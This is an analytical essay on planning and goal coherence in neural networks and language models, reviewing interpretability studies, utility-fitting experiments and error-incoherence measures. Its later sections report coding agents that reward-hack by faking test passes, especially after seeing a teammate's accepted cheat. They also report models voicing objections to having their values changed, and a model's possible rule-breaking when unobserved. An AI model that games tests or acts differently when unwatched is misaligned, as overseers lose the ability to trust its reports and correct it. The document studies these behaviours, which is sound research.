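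Someone who thinks the network has a single objective could reply that cautious play wins most games, so caution and look-ahead are both rough means to winning. A test by Sandmann and colleagues partly supports this. When they ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training data, the search put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Training would therefore have corrected the cautious habit if such positions had come up often enough. But predicting the network's next move requires knowing about that habit, and it doesn't help much to know that caution and look-ahead both developed as means to winning.

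### Words chosen in advance

It is less obvious that a language model plans at all, because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot, the model had internal activity representing "rabbit" before it reached the end of the second line. Changing this activity changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

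Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, turned this into a definition. A model plans if it represents a later word or idea, and that representation causes the model both to prepare for the word and to produce it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes similar criteria. The causal requirement matters because a model that always printed the same word would be predictable without planning.

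Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". A model that continues a sentence about someone who handles financial records should choose "an" if it is going to output "accountant" next. Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters usually chose correctly, while the two smallest versions always chose "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" made the right article less likely. In cases that models had got wrong, boosting such features fivefold often corrected the article, but boosting random features did not.

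The models had more trouble with couplets. When the researchers replaced the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for ordinary rhymes. But the words before the new rhyme didn't prepare for it any better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have piecemeal planning abilities rather than one general mechanism. A model learns to plan for an article because choosing the wrong one is a common mistake in training, and it may never learn to plan for a rhyme. This fits Turner's view of planning as a set of learned habits better than Ruthenis's view of it as general-purpose search, at least for models of this size.

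*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily a probe can mislead by detecting information that a model doesn't use. Ma and Rui tested three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe just after it. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the other rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they need it. The test used only five pairs of prompts, and the uncertainty range for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

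The planned items in these studies are single words. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to what people mean by a goal. It studies models as they write multi-step programs, such as sorting procedures, and locates attention heads that encode the next step before the model writes it. Copying this encoding can make a model carry out the same step in a different programming language, where the text is quite different. The goal is therefore not tied to a particular sequence of words, and a model could in principle pursue it by several routes. The researchers also translated the heads' output into English, and they report informative descriptions of a misaligned model's intentions.

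That is the best evidence so far that a language model represents goals separately from the actions that achieve them. But these goals are steps that change as the program progresses, and they come from a task that somebody set. They resemble the delivery robot's "key in hand", which the planner adopts and drops as needed. The experiments don't show whether these goals serve a lasting objective, or whether the model searches among alternatives.

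*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) has a similar limit. It examines a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square, and finds that the model encodes a rough map with its own position and the goal's. When the model reasons before it moves, it then encodes less about the map and more about the next action. Because the task supplied the goal, these findings don't show what the model would pursue without one.

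These models are also small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after the model has made a mistake. Reinforcement learning may encourage it more, because the model continues from its own earlier words. If so, the coding agents that companies now train this way could plan considerably more than the models in these experiments.

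### What a plan leaves open

Suppose researchers looked inside the delivery robot and found the plan "drawer, key, cupboard, charger". The robot might be following a fixed routine, without having searched for the plan. Its low-battery shard might have set a temporary target. It might want only to deliver as many parcels as possible, or it might have come to value keys. The plan would be the same in all four cases, but the robot would behave differently in each once the cupboard was open or the parcels were gone.

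To find a mesa-objective, researchers would have to show that the robot considered other plans and identify what scored them. They would then have to change the scoring and check that the robot chose different plans while its beliefs about the building stayed the same. The Sokoban studies do the first part well. Most of the other interventions, including those in the maze, change the network's representation of where things are or what comes next, which is closer to changing a belief or a plan than a preference. Pushing Leela away from caution is closer to changing a preference, but it changed how the network chose among moves that its look-ahead had already found.

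Finding several influences inside a network doesn't show that it has several objectives. An old-fashioned chess program might score a position by adding up points for pieces, king safety and room to move. Researchers without the code would find three influences, could strengthen or weaken each one, and would see that each decided the move in some positions but not in others. The program would still have a single objective, which is the total score.

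To rule out a single objective, researchers would have to find contexts in which the system's preference between the same two outcomes reverses while its beliefs about how to reach them stay the same. The straight-line effect in the maze may be an example, but a bad estimate of distance would also explain it. Leela's cautious moves are a better example, because the network's estimate of the outcome is higher for the move it doesn't play. Even then, researchers would need a fairly complete inventory of the network's circuits. Mini and colleagues knew that they had missed some of the cheese circuits, and another circuit they hadn't found could have been weighing the cheese against the corner.

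Researchers also risk finding things that aren't there. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard methods of the time, parts of its brain appeared to respond. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can yield plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The evidence for plans in the Sokoban and chess studies therefore depends on their comparisons with random probes, random directions and untrained networks.

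### How complete an account can get

Nobody has a complete account of the mechanisms in a large model, and some of the main groups no longer make it their priority. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason for the change is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision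 for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes the tangled neurons of early image networks mostly to design flaws, and finds that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret once ordinary improvements remove those flaws.

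If that holds for language models, researchers could list many more of the influences on a decision, but they would still need to work out how those influences combine. For example, someone who fully understood Leela's look-ahead would have predicted thousands of winning moves that the network doesn't play.

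## Do language models become more coherent as they become more capable?

Nobody can yet read a large model's objectives from its circuits, so most of the evidence about coherence comes from models' outputs and actions. Ruthenis and other critics expect an agent's values to merge as its capability grows. If they are right, more capable language models should be more consistent, but a model can be consistent in several ways.

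Suppose a coding agent finds a broken test and can either report it or fake a pass. The agent has consistent stated preferences if it gives the same answer however people ask which option it prefers. It acts consistently over long tasks if it is still working on the right problem after six hours. It pursues one goal across contexts if it makes the same choice alone, in a team, and when nobody is checking. An agent can have one of these kinds of consistency without the others, and so can a person. For example, a clerk can give good answers in an ethics course and still falsify his expenses for years.

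Only consistency across contexts is direct evidence about whether a system has a single mesa-objective. The critics' prediction would gain support if more capable models ranked outcomes the same way in very different contexts and acted on that ranking. Finding that the strongest models reverse their preferences between contexts as often as weak ones do would count against it. Shard theory is harder to test this way, because Turner also expects many agents to become more coherent eventually.

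### Fitting a utility function to answers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested the stated preferences of 23 language models. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They then asked each model to choose between two outcomes by answering "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only a selection, favouring pairs where the preference looked close or that included outcomes they had rarely compared.

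They fitted the answers with a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible scores with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* with a probability of Φ(0.6), or 73%. The researchers adjusted the means and variances to match the recorded choices, then checked whether the scores also predicted choices that they had left out of the fitting. If a model's preferences ran in circles, no set of scores would predict them well.

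The scores predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Larger models were more decisive and had fewer cyclic preferences like those of Gustafsson's professor. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. Answering at random would produce one 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three questions are cycles. In larger models, a gamble's score was also closer to the average score of its possible results, which it should equal under expected-utility theory.

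Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether these scores matched the models' answers to open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum a model would save from a fire. They counted how often each model named the option with its highest score. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small one, did so 36.6% of the time. The link grows with scale, but the models were still answering questions rather than acting on their choices.

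Larger models also objected more to futures in which their preferences, especially strong ones, had reversed. An agent that had merged its values and wanted to protect them would give such answers. But the researchers measured only the models' stated preferences, and they point out that this doesn't show models resisting changes to their values.

The good fit has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, reached 93.6%, compared with 95.6% for the best of the seven, so a model evidently no longer has to be very large to give orderly answers. The paper then used the rankings in tests of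 behaviour, and its subtitle includes the phrase "utility-behavior gap".

### Answers that change with the question

The most criticized result in *Utility Engineering* concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare saving different numbers of lives, *N*, in different countries and fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, for each country. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

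A mild preference can produce such a dramatic figure. Suppose *a* is 0.3 for both countries, so that saving ten lives instead of one raises the score by 0.3 × ln 10 = 0.69. If one Japanese life scores 0.69 more than one American life, the exchange rate is ten to one. Yet with variances of 0.5, the model would choose the Japanese life over the American one only about 75% of the time. The exchange rate is large because the score rises so little with the number of lives, which may just mean that the number has little effect on the model's choices.

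*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that GPT-4o's apparent preference for some countries' people over others depends on the available answers. The preference appeared when GPT-4o had to rate comparisons on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it consistently valued people from different countries equally.

Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They noticed that models sometimes choose the same letter, "A" or "B", in both orders, and argued that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has no other way to do so. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the scores then predict other choices much better. This is a reasonable defence of the fitting method, but it doesn't explain why a model that leans one way under forced choice should drop that preference once it is allowed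 to express none.

The results also depend on how the question is worded and whether the model reasons before answering. One reader rephrased the question and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. According to a comment on *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika reported that letting models reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to one. He suggested thinking of the two sets of answers as fast and slow values, and agreed with a critic that the models don't contain a single utility function. This concession supports shard theory, since a model that values lives differently when it deliberates is much like a person who uses different shards when doing philosophy and when choosing lunch.

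Forced choice also hides how often models decline to choose when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the option of answering preference questions with "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends". Such an answer could reflect indifference, a gap like the one Petersen's mule has between hay and water, or a preference that varies with details the question left out. The completeness that *Utility Engineering* found in larger models is therefore partly a product of a questionnaire that didn't offer these options.

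The rankings do stay similar under some changes to the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long extracts from software projects. The scores that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each gave the outcomes stayed highly correlated across these versions. But none of the changes gave the models a reason to rank the outcomes differently, and a person's preferences would probably also stay the same after unrelated work.

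Models seem to have a robust broad ordering of outcomes, but their close comparisons are fragile. When a list includes both kayaks and asteroid strikes, many of the comparisons are easy, and a model could answer those consistently just by knowing what most people would prefer. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a more demanding design, in which one outcome varies in steps and the model compares each step with the same fixed statement. If each step is better than the one before, a model with a single ranking should change its answer at most once. Changing back and forth would be a sign of inconsistency, which a good average fit can hide.

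### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied consistency through mistakes. They wanted to know whether a failing model tends to fail the same way every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. They ran the same model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

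error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For coding tasks, the researchers counted each test that a program passed as 1 and each that it failed as 0, so a perfect program scores 1 on every test. Suppose three invented models each try a task with two tests ten times:

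| Model | Passes test 1 | Passes test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10 times | 0 times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 5 times | 5 times | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Reliable | 9 times | 9 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The stubborn and erratic models fail equally often, and the measure separates them as intended. But the reliable model, which most people would call the most coherent of the three, has the highest error-incoherence. If a model has the same pass rate on every test, its error-incoherence equals that pass rate, so it rises as the model improves, until the model stops failing altogether.

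The clearest result is that variance made up more of models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

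*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts may scatter more because of the questions, rather than any incoherence in the model. A short argument may be able to support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make nearly any answer look plausible, whatever model is answering. It also matters why a model reasons for longer. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model but Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to correct themselves.

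How error-incoherence changes with model size depends on the difficulty of the questions. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general-knowledge questions, while Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest ones. In all three families, larger models answered more questions correctly. On the hardest questions, the Qwen3 models' bias fell faster with size than their variance did.

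Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. They describe this as an attempt to train a mesa-optimizer. As the networks grew, they improved faster at identifying the right destination than at reaching it reliably, so variance made up more of the remaining error. This is relevant to the regress because the objective was known and fixed, yet a network could still look less coherent as it got better at pursuing it.

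RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that in most of the experiments coherence rose with size or stayed the same. He also objected that the measure counts a rock as perfectly coherent but gives an error-incoherence of almost 100% to a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which hardly ever errs. One of the researchers agreed that the original term, "incoherence", had caused confusion, and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

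RobertM is right that the measure can't show whether a very capable system would pursue a goal. The paper concludes that advanced AI will probably fail in ways that serve no stable goal, which goes well beyond its evidence from test questions and 2025 models. But the results count against a simple form of the critics' prediction, that every increase in capability makes a model's remaining errors more systematic.

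A commenter on RobertM's essay suggested distinguishing absolute coherence, the ability to put many steps together, from relative coherence, which is how well a system's parts work together compared with how well they could. Google can do far more than it could when it had ten employees, but its departments probably interfere with one another more. AI companies are training models to work on longer tasks, so absolute coherence is likely to keep growing. An agent with hundreds of poorly coordinated shards could still finish a week's work, as companies with poorly coordinated departments do.

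Error-incoherence also differs from dependence on context. Someone who always prefers the gym voucher in front of her mirror and the bakery voucher at the bakery has no variance in either place, yet she has no single ranking. An agent with one goal may still make variable errors because it is clumsy. In the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues varied both the random sampling and the worked examples before each question, so the variance they measured combines randomness with some effect of context.

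They further divide bias into a part that comes from a model failing to meet its training objective and a part that comes from the training objective differing from what people intended. These are roughly the gaps that inner and outer alignment describe, though the first can occur without a mesa-objective. They think their tasks contained little of the second kind, because the tasks had clear correct answers. If developers reward the wrong thing, greater capability could remove the variance and leave a model that does the wrong thing very consistently.

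### When a teammate has already cheated

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to testing whether one goal governs behavior in different contexts. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 coding agents, counting each working session of a model as an agent. The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade special code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

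When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier programs. Of the agents who saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

A teammate's cheat could have shown the others how to cheat or suggested that cheating was allowed. The experiments support both explanations. With no teammate's work to read, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Copying remained common despite the penalty, so the example itself seems to matter too.

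Other models changed less, or not at all. Adding one accepted cheat to the file raised cheating from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the broken test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Opus 5.5 may be more firmly committed to the rule, but this is only one kind of task. Vaid also cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

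These experiments did not compare models of different capability, so they can't show a trend. They do show that a few words in a file can lead a capable model from 2026 to break a rule it otherwise follows. This should not have happened if such models already applied one fixed ranking of honest and dishonest conduct everywhere. However, a model whose only goal was to get its work accepted would have behaved in much the same way.

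### Did the habit carry over?

Vaid also gave agents a second problem with an empty file. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat while working on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. This seems hard to reconcile with a purely contextual reading. If seeing a teammate's cheat activates a cheating shard, the shard should be inactive when the file contains no such cheat.

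But the agents solved both problems in one conversation, so the earlier cheat was still in the model's input and therefore part of the context in Pope and Turner's sense. Vaid checked this by giving the second problem to a fresh agent who received only the first agent's notes. The habit mostly disappeared without the earlier conversation. The fresh agents cheated 39% of the time after an accepted cheat and 32% after an empty file, a gap that could easily be chance in groups of 168.

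The carry-over therefore rules out a narrow contextual reading, in which agents cheat only on a particular problem or when the file currently contains a cheat. A broader reading, in which the whole conversation counts as context, is still possible but predicts less, and shard theorists would have to say in advance which parts of the conversation will matter. Vaid's results suggest that evidence about what the system tolerates matters, but so does the problem. In networks of 256 agents with a planted cheater, cheating spread on one problem, reaching 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the other problem.

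A habit would need a lasting record to persist. Agents increasingly keep notes and share files, and developers may train later models on the work of earlier ones. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that enters such a memory or training set would make later agents cheat in general. If it did, a response that began in one context could become the model's disposition in every context.

### One objective with complicated terms

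Suppose an agent gains 5 points for passing the tests and loses 8 for cheating, but loses only 2 if its team has already accepted the same cheat. Working alone, it would score 5 − 8 = −3 by cheating, so it doesn't cheat. If its team has accepted the cheat, it would score 5 − 2 = 3, so it cheats. The agent has one objective in both cases, which includes a term for what the team accepts.

Suppose another agent has two shards. One favours passing the tests and always bids 5. The other favours following rules and bids 8 when the agent works alone, but only 2 after the team has accepted a cheat. The team's acceptance changes the value of an outcome in the first agent and how active a shard is in the second. But both agents make exactly the same choices, so no one could tell them apart from any record of their behaviour.

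A utility function that takes circumstances into account, like the dieter's *U*(*s*, *c*), can fit almost any stable pattern of choices. One could prevent this by excluding some circumstances, which is roughly how Gustafsson treats the vouchers. But whether a teammate's example is a legitimate thing to care about is a question about the agent's values, which the experiment was supposed to reveal.

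Researchers can still ask which description predicts new cases with fewer assumptions. In Vaid's experiments, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat divided the odds of cheating by about 25 in general but only about 7 once the file had accepted the cheat. If a single objective added one fixed amount to the log-odds for a warning and another for acceptance, a warning would divide the odds by the same factor in both situations. A single objective therefore needs an extra term for the combination. Shard theorists can say that acceptance weakens the shard that responds to warnings, but their theory doesn't predict the factor of 7 either.

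Looking inside the model helps only a little in telling whether it has one objective or many shards. Vaid trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect statements that cheating was permitted, on a scale where 0 is the model working alone and 1 is the model after someone has told it that cheating is allowed. When the model saw a file with an accepted cheat, it scored 0.49, which suggests that the file changed what the model believed was permitted. But a change in belief can alter the behavior of an agent with one objective as easily as that of an agent with many shards.

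Behaviour can make a model look more or less coherent than it is. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* are wide-ranging, but answering a questionnaire is a single context, and the shards active in it could produce an orderly ranking that has little influence elsewhere. A model with one hidden goal, on the other hand, might follow the rules when it expected someone to check and break them when it didn't, which would look the same as having one shard for being watched and another for being alone.
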